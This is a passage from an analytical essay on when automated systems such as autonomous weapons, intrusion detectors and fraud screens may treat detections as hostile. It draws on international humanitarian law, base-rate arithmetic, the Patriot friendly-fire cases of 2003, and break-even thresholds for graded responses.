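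A declaration such as Britain's in 1982 therefore cannot by itself make a merchant ship a target. The manual does accept that a commander might more readily presume a hostile purpose in a ship found in the zone without permission, which is a modest form of the argument from warnings. But the ship's presence is only one fact to weigh with its course, speed, cargo and silence, and the commander may not presume hostility from presence alone.

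Courts have reached the same result on land. Dragomir Milošević commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and his defence argued that attacks were lawful because of the kind of area they hit. Sari recounts that the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected this in 2009 and required an examination of who and what the attackers had targeted in each incident. In a case over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the tribunal looked for credible intelligence to support the claim that enemy forces were inside the walls, and found none.

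### How much doubt is too much

The first Additional Protocol requires commanders to presume civilian status when there is doubt, which is the opposite of a presumption of hostility. For objects, the protocol's presumption covers only those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, so it does not apply to an incoming missile.

The protocol's rules on attacks also apply less widely at sea than people tend to assume. They cover warfare on land, at sea or in the air that may affect civilians on land, so they govern a munition that hunts radars along a coast. A ship that fires at an aircraft over open ocean falls mainly under the separate law of naval and air warfare, which also requires commanders to do what is feasible to confirm that they are attacking a military objective.

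States disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack. Sari collects their positions:

| Source | When doubt should hold back an attack |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt means looking for more information |
| United Kingdom | Only "substantial doubt" gives the target the benefit |
| Norway | Unless the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | Unless there is reasonable certainty |
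| United States | Unless the attacker has an honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

The United States never joined the protocol, and its military's *Law of War Manual* long stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision changed this by instructing commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

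Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the harm that a misidentification would do. That resembles the comparison of M and F above. But the formula lets an operator with no evidence shoot if M is large enough, whereas the protocol makes the operator start by presuming the target is civilian and find evidence against that. An auditor can check for this presumption directly. Norway's test would rule out attacking a ship in the imaginary shipping zone just because it had entered, since exactly half the ships there were hostile.

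### Judging every strike in advance

When a weapon fires by itself, nobody can have doubts at the last moment, so the ICRC wants the user to judge every possible strike beforehand. According to its 2026 paper, no commander can foresee everything that might set off a weapon roaming a city for a day, and the only way to do the assessment honestly is to limit the number of things that can happen.

The ICRC wants a treaty that limits how long such a weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it may strike, and confines it to places without civilians or civilian objects. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that is impossible, the weapon should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Armed forces already do much of this, in some places by putting up barriers to keep civilians out.

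According to the paper, no amount of advance judgment is likely to be enough to justify presuming that a person is hostile. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps legal protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy can lawfully be attacked during the theft. A sensor would detect a person carrying a crate in both cases. States also disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk.

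The paper also argues that a user cannot excuse a missing precaution by pointing out that the weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If a slower weapon would have allowed a warning or a last look, and using it was feasible, the law may require the slower weapon. Lack of time is therefore a good reason only when the enemy set the pace, as with an incoming missile. That is usually not the case when an army sends out its own munition to look for trucks.

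Sari disagrees about when the checking ends. The protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and Sari breaks this duty into four steps. The attacker gathers information, judges its reliability, decides whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirms that the object about to be hit is the one the information describes. Sari calls this last step individuation, and it can only be done for a particular object. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry.

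When a weapon picks its own targets from a category, the commander has no specific object to assess at launch, because the sensor detects the object only later. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty at activation, and that it stays in force until the system has identified the actual target. People do some of the work before launch and the machine does some afterwards.

The two positions are closer than they look, because the ICRC also insists that users keep gathering information, where feasible, during an attack and cancel it if it turns out to be unlawful. They disagree over whether software can carry out any part of a legal duty. For the ICRC, machines may do technical tasks, but only people can determine that an attack is lawful. Sari's reading sets a higher standard for the evidence about each individual target but is more open to software collecting it. The duty is one of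 effort, not result, so the time available affects what counts as enough.

Sari's point is harder for a presumption of hostility to satisfy than the ICRC's. A commander who follows the ICRC could clear civilians from a stretch of desert, confirm that only enemy tanks could match the profile, and let the weapon operate. Sari would still want to know what evidence the system had that this particular object was a tank, and an auditor needs to find that evidence in the log. The last reading before impact has to be good enough to distinguish the target from the object most likely to be mistaken for it, and the system has to record that reading.

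### Those who would allow more

In 2013 the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher published *Out of the Loop*, the best-known defence of autonomous weapons. They argued that a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians can still be lawful where there are no civilians, such as a remote desert where only tanks are moving. The ICRC would not object to much of that, but Schmitt and Thurnher differed from it by opposing a pre-emptive ban. They thought designers could set a weapon to hold fire above a chosen level of doubt, and that a commander might even have a duty to use an autonomous weapon if it would spare more civilians than the alternatives.

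That argument depends on performance that someone would have to demonstrate where the weapon will operate. A doubt setting also helps only if the sensors measure whatever is in doubt. Software can report 97 percent confidence that an object is a pickup truck without having any information about who is driving it.

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood raises a separate objection to the ICRC's demand that users be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), he points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so they are not very hard to explain. Where a system does contain an opaque model, Wood thinks explanations mainly help the engineers who build and repair it, and that soldiers gain more from training with it and learning how it behaves. An explanation might even make them trust it too much. His argument is persuasive about explanation,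 but it does not weaken the case for requiring prediction, which a person needs in order to judge strikes in advance. The ICRC worries most about weapons that keep learning after activation, which it regards as probably indiscriminate by nature. Experience with an earlier version of such a weapon may not help users predict its behavior.

The American government has long held that existing law is enough and that autonomy can protect civilians. A paper it submitted to the Geneva weapons talks in 2018 gave examples, including munitions that disable themselves and robots that reduce the need for soldiers to fire at once in self-defence. The robot example is in tension with the argument from speed. If nobody in the machine is at risk, it can wait before firing, and much of the case for presuming hostility no longer applies.

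### Two readings of the landmine ban

The ICRC traces more than a century of decisions by states about mines, the simplest devices that presume hostility. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval contact mines must become harmless once the navy that laid them lost control of them. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricted landmines, and a stricter version in 1996 added requirements for fencing and monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states judged these measures inadequate for mines that a person sets off and banned those mines in 1997, but mines against vehicles remain lawful.

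The ICRC sees the ban on anti-personnel mines as a model. States tried warnings and technical fixes, found that these did not protect people, and banned mines triggered by people but not those triggered by vehicles. The ICRC would make the same distinction for autonomous weapons, and would do so early, because the bans that worked best covered weapons that armies had not yet used, such as lasers designed to blind.

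Opponents draw different lessons from the same history. A pressure fuse measures only weight, so its failure is weak evidence about a weapon with better sensors, and a ban written around today's technology could also rule out improvements. The United States, Russia and China, the states that mattered most to critics of the landmine ban, never joined it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since decided to leave. A March 2026 ThePrint report on the autonomous weapons talks attributed these withdrawals to Russian threats. Opponents conclude that a ban lasts only until its members feel in danger.

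Both readings leave out how the danger changes over time. Much of the harm from mines came years after the fighting, when the army had gone and farmers and children had come back. The sensors had not got worse, but the people around the mines had changed. Better sensors might reduce that danger, though a reliable off switch or a short active life would address it more directly. The withdrawals show that frightened governments value such weapons, but not that the weapons can distinguish between the people who step on them.

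### What the 2026 conference decided

States could have settled some of this in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the same convention, but they put most of it off. The convention's expert group on autonomous weapons had just completed its latest three-year mandate and, according to a UN transcript, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The group's draft text relied on the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which was broad enough for governments that disagree on most other points.

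The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and that states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so a few can block a decision. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

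Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report. Russian procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The Swiss chair called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and some observers suggested a new process outside the convention. That also has a precedent in the 1997 landmine ban, which came out of separate talks that Canada began after the convention's 1996 compromise disappointed the states that wanted more.

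No new treaty will settle the dispute over advance judgment before 2028, so anyone approving a system now has to rely on existing law, national policy and their own reasons.

### When the presumption is defensible

The arguments and the law together suggest six conditions.

1. Innocent entrants are rare in the zone, because something keeps them out or a warning has reached them and they had somewhere else to go.
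2. An innocent entrant would find it hard to produce the reading that triggers the response.
3. The threat sets the pace, so that waiting for more evidence would do more harm than a mistaken response.
4. A named person has thought through everything that could trigger the system in this place during these hours, and has signed for it.
5. The system has limits on area, time and number of responses, and someone can stop it.
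6. An innocent entrant has a way out, such as turning back, answering or surrendering.

A lethal system should meet all of these conditions, although giving the target a way out matters less when nobody is aboard. A system whose response is mild and can be quickly undone by the operator may need to meet fewer. The ICRC would go further and reject any autonomous weapon aimed at people, whatever else its owner could show.

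The presumption can be justified for a warship far out at sea in wartime with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Phalanx applies narrow tests before firing, the speed of the incoming missile determines how fast the ship must respond, the gun's range is short, and an operator can stop it. The signed approval should cover a particular period and patrol area, and should name the friendly ships and aircraft that may come close. Near a port or a busy air route, the crew should return the gun to the mode in which it recommends firing and a person approves. In peacetime the law of self-defence governs the ship, and the crew needs more reason to expect an attack before choosing automatic mode.

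The presumption is much harder to justify for a border strip than for a ship. The demilitarised zone between the two Koreas is 4 kilometres wide, fenced, mined and almost empty. South Korea has tried out the SGR-A1 there, a sentry gun whose cameras and software can pick out people automatically, though its maker has said that a person must give the order to fire. That requirement is sound, because the sensors detect anyone, hostile or not. A man on foot takes about three-quarters of an hour to walk 4 kilometres, so there is no need to respond instantly. He may also be defecting, like the North Korean soldier who ran across the border at Panmunjom in November 2017 while soldiers from his own side shot at him. The case is weaker still where people live next to a line, as at the "yellow line" in Gaza, where residents have often been unable to tell where the line ran. It is defensible to sound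 an alarm and send a patrol for every detection in a strip. The case for treating every detection as hostile comes much closer to the case for a ship if the strip's weapons respond only to tanks, in wartime and with civilians kept out.

Automatic defences on a company network do not kill anyone, and the owner can set up places where the presumption of hostility is nearly always right, such as a decoy server that no employee has any reason to use. A connection to it has few innocent causes, mainly a mistyped address or the company's own inventory software, which the administrator can list in advance. Software that spreads between machines and encrypts files can do serious damage in minutes, so it is reasonable to cut off the connecting computer at once, provided that the help desk can restore it quickly and the rule exempts machines such as those running a hospital's laboratory link. The presumption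 is weaker for the accounts laptop that sent four gigabytes at two in the morning, because new software, month-end work or a deadline could each explain the transfer. The company might still pause the transfer, depending on what the laptop holds. Once the transfer is paused, the emergency is over, and any action against the employee can wait until someone has asked what the files were.

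## Working out what share of detections is hostile

A decoy server is easy to tell from an accounts laptop without arithmetic, but most zones fall somewhere between the two. In those zones, the owner has to work out how often a flagged entrant is hostile, and people who guess tend to guess far too high.

### From counts to odds

The invented system from earlier watches 10,000 entrants, of whom 100 are hostile. With a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it flags 90 hostile entrants and 495 others, so about 15 percent of its 585 flags are correct.

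The figure of 10,000 has no effect on the answer. With a million entrants, every count would be a hundred times larger and the share would still be 15 percent. That leaves only the rates:

hostile share of detections = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

This is Bayes' rule. The numerator is the share of all entrants who are both hostile and flagged, here 0.009. The denominator adds the share who are innocent and flagged, 0.0495, and the division gives 15 percent, as before.

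The rule is easier to use in the form of odds, which compare hostile entrants with innocent ones instead of with the total. Before detection the odds are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. Flagging keeps 90 percent of the hostile side and 5 percent of the innocent side, so it multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, which is 18:

odds after detection = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The resulting odds are 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, so 2 of every 13 flags are right. Statisticians call the multiplier the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly a flag points towards hostility and is a property of the detector. The odds before detection depend on the zone.

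The odds form also shows how accurate a detector would have to be. Suppose the owner of this system wants nine flags in ten to be right, which means odds of 9 to 1. To get there from odds of 1 to 99, the system needs a detection rate 891 times its false-alarm rate. If the detection rate stays at 90 percent, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again. A second test with a ratio of 18 would raise the odds from 2:11 to 36:11, so 77 percent of the entrants who failed both tests would be hostile. But this works only if innocent entrants who fail the first test are no more likely than other innocent entrants to fail the second. That is often untrue in fraud screening. A casual worker whose irregular wages cause a mismatch has probably also moved house more often than most, and so is more likely to miss the letter asking for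 an explanation. An AI triage agent that rereads an alert without new information and always agrees with it has a ratio of 1, so its agreement does not change the odds.

### When the sensor reports only presence

Some sensors detect hostile and innocent entrants at the same rate. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vessels in a stretch of sea are hostile, and a radar detects 95 percent of vessels, whoever owns them. It will detect 95 of the 100 hostile vessels and 9,405 of the 9,900 innocent ones. The ratio of the two detection rates is 1, so detection does not change the odds that a vessel is hostile, and the hostile share of detections is 1 percent, the same as the base rate. A better radar of this kind would find more vessels but would not help the navy tell which ones are hostile.

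Anyone who presumes hostility from presence alone is therefore relying entirely on the base rate. In the imaginary shipping zone, a warning raised the hostile share from 1 percent to 50 percent only by keeping innocent captains away. A pressure mine is also a presence sensor, so the share of its detonations caused by hostile people depends only on who uses the path.

The ratio can fall below 1 because attackers have a reason to hide. If the radar picks up 90 percent of ordinary freighters but only 30 percent of small attack boats lying low, the ratio is one third. In a zone where half the vessels are hostile, only a quarter of the detected vessels would be hostile. An auditor should ask for evidence that the sensor detects hostile entrants at least as well as innocent ones.

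### Two hostile records in 100,000

The best-known use of this arithmetic in computer security is in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million audit records (log entries for what a user or program did) a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are hostile, or 2 in 100,000.

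Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are hostile. Even if a detector catches both, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how many of the other 99,998 events it flags.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Hostile share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
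| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |

The detection rate has much less effect. If the best detector in the table caught only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of its alarms would still be right. For rare threats, at least half of the alarms are right only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than roughly the base rate times the detection rate. Even a detector that flags only one innocent event in a thousand has a false-alarm rate fifty times too high here.

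The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson illustrated it with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

In an expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000, Axelsson compared test results for real detectors with a target of 70 percent detection and one false alarm per 100,000 events. Several raised ten to a thousand times too many false alarms. In tests on simulated or specially selected data, the anomaly detectors all fell short of the target, while a few other methods came close. Axelsson also drew on studies of control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most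 operators no longer trust an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

Axelsson called the starting figures subjective and wanted researchers to measure them. The unit being judged also affects the result. Suppose the detector judged each user's whole day instead of each event, and an intruder controlled one of 24 accounts. If the detector caught the intruder and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98 percent of its alarms would be correct. But it would not raise an alarm until evening, and it might be hard to keep the false-alarm rate that low when people's days vary so much. A false-alarm rate can't be interpreted unless the vendor says whether it is per packet, connection, user or day.

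### What has changed since

Detectors improved more slowly than traffic grew. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) estimates that false-alarm rates fell at best tenfold in nearly twenty years. It gives the example of a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37 percent of those packets would produce some 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled twelve alerts an hour, the campus would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

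No organisation would work that way, since software can group packets into connections and merge repeated alerts, and Erbacher accepts that counting by session makes the problem smaller. The calculation is best read as a warning about vendors' percentages. A stronger part of the paper is its survey of how researchers define their terms, which found the same name attached to quite different quantities. On the invented system with 10,000 entrants, four of the published definitions of "false alarm rate" would give these results:

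| What the researchers divided | "False alarm rate" |
|---|---|
| Innocent entrants flagged ÷ all innocent entrants | 5% |
| Innocent entrants flagged ÷ all entrants flagged | 85% |
| Hostile entrants missed ÷ all hostile entrants | 10% |
| Average of the 5 percent and the 10 percent | 7.5% |

Erbacher would drop the terms "false alarm rate" and "detection rate" and have papers publish the underlying counts. An auditor can keep the terms but should also ask for the counts, because anyone can recalculate the rates from the four cells of the table.

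Accuracy, the share of all entrants that the system classifies correctly, is an even worse measure. In a zone where 1 percent of entrants are hostile, the invented system scores 95 percent, while a system that never flagged anyone would score 99 percent. Test data can also mislead. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40 percent of the samples were attacks. On data like that, 92 percent of the invented system's flags would be right, compared with 15 percent in the zone, even though the detector would be equally good in both places.

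### What a real alert stream contains

Security teams rarely let outsiders count their alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 paper by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports such a count from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, a research centre with more than 17,000 users and a deliberately open network. Monitoring software with hand-written rules produced 14.4 million alerts there between December 2020 and July 2022.

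| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that succeeded | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The hostile share here depends on what "hostile" means. If it means a successful attack, about one alert in 13,000 is hostile. That figure rests on only three incidents, one of which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. If "hostile" means hostile intent, the share is between 27 percent (if every unknown alert is benign) and 51 percent (if every one is an attack).

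Even the lower figure may be too high, though. To identify failed attacks, Yang and colleagues took the alerts that had led the centre's software to block an address automatically, then removed those they could trace to legitimate activity. They counted any alert that nobody could explain as hostile. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

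The automatic blocks are the closest the data comes to a system that treats its detections as hostile, and the centre had limited them to patterns in which it had high confidence. Of the 6.5 million alerts that led to blocks, about 39 percent came from legitimate activity, such as scans by security firms working for the centre. The network alerts also missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Three raised no alert, and the fourth raised only unrelated ones. In most of the 11 attacks, the intruder had got into a real user's account, and on an open network such a login looks much like a researcher logging in from abroad.

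Newer detectors can do better, at least on the cases they pass to people. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents inside a company, automatically screens their sessions and sends the suspicious ones to analysts. The analysts judged 34 percent of these to be real problems and 49 percent to be false alarms. In the remaining 17 percent, the detector was right about the activity but nobody meant harm, often because the activity came from the company's own security testers. Together, the false alarms and harmless activity mean that at least 66 percent of the sessions sent to analysts were not hostile. The true share may be higher, because the most common real problem was an exposed password or other credential, which can happen without an attacker.

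### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

The same arithmetic applies when the response is a missile. Patriot, an American ground-based air defence system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classes as threats. In 2003 its computer classified them by programmed criteria, such as flight path, rather than by machine learning.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed how Patriot performed during the invasion of Iraq. The United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot units, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought heavy missile attacks would require this. But in 30 days Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board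 put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to 1.

Patriot units engaged all nine missiles and also shot down two friendly aircraft. Early on 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The computer had classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot after the system classed the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

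American Patriot units made 11 engagements in all, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, according to *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) by John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who studied the incidents. Measured against all 41,000 flights, two errors is one in 20,500, a rate at which a tester might well approve the system. The odds form also gives 18 percent, since 9 missiles to 41,000 flights, multiplied by 20,500, is 9 missiles to 2 friendly aircraft.

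Eleven engagements are too few to show what the system would do over many wars, because they are statistically consistent with a long-run friendly share anywhere from about 2 to about 52 percent.

Counting observations instead of aircraft gives a much lower error rate, but two of the 11 targets were still friendly. Many batteries could see each aircraft, so the board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly one. The error rate per observation was therefore perhaps one in a million, but there were correspondingly more observations of friendly aircraft.

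If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, 900 of the 902 targets would have been hostile. An automatic protocol made sense for that kind of war.

The odds were so poor in the Tornado case because of how the software recognised anti-radiation missiles. Its criteria were drawn from the many types available around the world. According to the board of inquiry in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), this made them very broad, and they should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. A descending Tornado met them. In the odds form, broad criteria raise the false-alarm rate, which does the most damage where the weapon they describe is rare. None of the 11 targets was an anti-radiation missile, so the one engagement of that class was a mistake.

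The battery had also queried the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder and received no answer. An enemy missile never answers, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer. If one in 100 fails, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, but this raises odds of 9 to 41,000 to only about a 2 percent chance. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted transponder system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for an alternative, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

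In a December 2004 statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, the U.S. Army expressed regret for the deaths but stressed that Patriot had intercepted and destroyed nine missiles out of nine and had undoubtedly saved many lives. The Defense Science Board largely agreed. It counted eight interceptions as certain and the ninth as probable, and called the missile defence a substantial success. The army's reply is about the detection rate, which was close to perfect, and doesn't answer the complaint about false alarms, that nearly one target in five was friendly.

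The scarcity of enemy missiles determined how far the false-alarm rate needed to fall, but base rates do not explain why the software made its mistakes. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, attributes the Patriot incidents to a gap between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. Better criteria and working transponders would have lowered the false-alarm rate. The army later added a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent to each engagement.

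### Estimating the base rate before deployment

Before measuring anything, an owner has to write down what counts as hostile and what counts as one entrant. Without those definitions, the figures from the Illinois centre could support a base rate thousands of times too high or too low. The most reliable method is then to thoroughly investigate a random sample of all entrants, flagged or not.

Suppose a benefits agency examines 500 claims chosen at random and finds two that are fraudulent. Its best estimate of the base rate is 0.4 percent, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 0.05 to 1.4 percent. If the agency finds none, the base rate may still be as high as about 0.6 percent, by a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the sample size. Records of past fraud cases are a poor substitute for a random sample because they include only people already selected for investigation.

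An auditor can also use a sample to quickly check a vendor's promises. Correct flags cannot outnumber hostile entrants. So if at most 1.4 percent of claims are fraudulent and the system flags 5.3 percent, at most about a quarter of the flags can be correct, however good the detector is.

The owner can also run the system silently for a few weeks, recording its flags without acting on them, and then investigate the flags. This measures the hostile share directly, without Bayes' rule. Working backwards from the number of flags to the base rate is risky, because a small error in the false-alarm rate can make the result badly wrong. If the invented system flags 5.85 percent of entrants and its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, the base rate is 1 percent. If the false-alarm rate is really 5.5 percent, the base rate is only about 0.4 percent.

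By the same rule of thumb, showing that a false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 innocent trials without a single false alarm. Few military exercises come close to that, so even one or two errors in an exercise deserve attention. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000, and that an exercise in April 2002 produced simulated engagements of friendly forces. The planners therefore had a warning about false alarms before the war, and could have compared it with the number of flights they expected.

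An organisation can rarely rely on another's figures to estimate what share of its own detections is hostile. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of the economics of using language models in security teams, reports that daily alert volumes differ between organisations by orders of magnitude and that no standard benchmark exists. Even two clients of the same security centre may not be comparable. In *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a large educational institution with more than 50,000 internal addresses had over 28 million alerts, while an IT company with a tenth as many addresses had fewer than 500,000. That centre also counted an alert as correct only if it led to an incident report, and it did not report most failed attacks, so its hostile share would look far lower than that of a centre that counted every attempt.

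### Stating the range

Sometimes nobody can take a sample, because the zone does not exist yet or the threat has never appeared there. The owner can then calculate the hostile share for the lowest and highest plausible base rates and show both results to the person who signs.

| Base rate | Sensor that reports only presence (ratio 1) | Invented system (ratio 18) | Very strong detector (ratio 1,000) |
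|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 67% | 99% |

A single figure from the middle of such a table would leave out most of what matters. For the benefits agency with two frauds in 500 claims, between about 1 and 20 percent of the flags from a detector with a ratio of 18 would be correct, with a best estimate of 7 percent. The agency would not know where in that range the true figure lay, but it could already rule out treating a flag as a finding of fraud.

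In wartime the range can be much wider. Suppose planners before the invasion of Iraq had expected 5 to 500 enemy missiles and two mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft. The hostile share would then have ranged from 71 percent to more than 99 percent. A range that wide favors a protocol that lets crews switch between automatic and supervised firing as the number of incoming missiles becomes clear.

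It often helps to calculate how high the base rate would have to be for the presumption to hold. The hostile share that a response requires depends on the harm each kind of error does. If an agency wants nine accusations in ten to be right, and the likelihood ratio is 18, a third of all claimants would have to be cheating. An official who can't estimate the base rate to within a factor of ten can usually still say whether that is believable. However, the Dutch officials who assumed that eighty percent of child care benefit recipients were fraudsters would have believed it. The approval should therefore name the evidence for the base rate, the person who supplied it and the date, since the rate can change as the people in the zone change.

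## Choosing the response and the confirming check

Whether it is good enough for 7 percent or 67 percent of flags to be right depends on what the owner intends to do about them. An agency can reasonably send a polite question to a group of people who are nearly all innocent, but it can't reasonably fine them. The break-even formula used earlier for naval gunfire gives the share of flags that must be right to justify each response.

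### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that a flagged entrant is hostile. F is the harm that the response does to an innocent entrant, and M is the harm that a hostile entrant does if the operator lets it go. Responding does harm only when the entrant is innocent, so its average cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding back costs p × M on average. Responding is better when

(1 − p) × F < p × M, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

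If an agency thinks that wrongly fining someone is 19 times as bad as letting a cheat go, it needs the probability of fraud to be above 19 ÷ 20, or 95 percent, before it fines anyone. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which gives a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 percent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, so an agency can set it by deciding how much worse a false accusation is than a missed fraud, without putting a price on either.

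Owners can easily overstate M, which should include only the harm that the response prevents. Many of the people Michigan accused had stopped drawing benefits years earlier, so an immediate finding of fraud prevented no further loss. If a response prevents only half the harm, M halves, and the threshold in the 19-to-1 case rises from 95 to 97.4 percent. Some responses also harm bystanders, whether or not the entrant is hostile. If that harm is C, the threshold becomes (F + C) ÷ (F + M).

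The formula also compares responding only with doing nothing, although a milder response is often available. Suppose the company with the accounts laptop estimates these costs for the 2 a.m. transfer.

| Response | Harm to an innocent employee | Loss prevented if it is theft | Probability needed, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the transfer | $50 | $9,000 | 0.6% |
| Lock the account | $500 | $9,500 | 5% |

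An analyst who thinks there is a 9 percent chance of theft should pause the transfer rather than lock the account. Compared with pausing the transfer, locking the account does $450 more harm if the employee is innocent and prevents only $500 more loss if there is theft, so it is worth doing only when the chance of theft is above 47 percent. A severe response has to be better than the next mildest one, and an approval document that compares it only with inaction will make it look much easier to justify than it is.

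### A ladder of responses

The same reasoning can be applied to a whole range of responses. The weights below are invented, and an owner should replace them.

| Response | Example | Can the operator undo it? | Weight, F to M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Record an odd connection | Yes | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Warn | Ask a claimant about a mismatch | Mostly | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Delay | Pause a file transfer | Yes, if someone reviews it soon | 1 to 19 | 5% |
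| Restrict | Lock an account, withhold a payment | Partly | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Penalise | Impose a fine or a debt | Slowly, and not its effects | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Attack | Shoot | No | 1 to 1,000 for a missile with no crew, 290 to 37 for a possible airliner | 0.1% to 89% |

The last row is an exception because an attack on something with nobody aboard can do less harm than a false accusation. An operator may therefore need less evidence to shoot down an incoming missile than to fine a claimant. The legal requirements for an attack still apply, whatever the ratio.

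Whether an operator actually undoes a response matters more than whether it can. Suppose that withholding a payment does 1 unit of harm to an innocent person if the agency restores it within a day and 40 units if it does not, and that missing a fraud does 1 unit. If the agency always restored payments on time, withholding would be justified above a 50 percent probability of fraud. If it did so nine times out of ten, the average harm would be 4.9 units and the threshold would rise to 83 percent. An auditor should therefore time some real reversals. Australia could easily cancel a Robodebt debt, but many people waited years for it to do so. One remedy is to make delays and restrictions lapse automatically unless a named person renews them, so that a neglected case ends in the entrant's favour.

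### What a second test is worth

Few detectors are accurate enough to justify the more severe responses on their own. Suppose 100 of 100,000 entrants are hostile, and a test flags 95 percent of the hostile entrants and 1 percent of the others. The operator can give everyone it flags a second test with the same rates.

| Group | Hostile | Innocent | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entrants | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
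| Failed the first test | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Failed both, tests independent | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Failed both, second test repeats the first | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Failed both, one false alarm in ten repeats | 90 | 109 | 45% |

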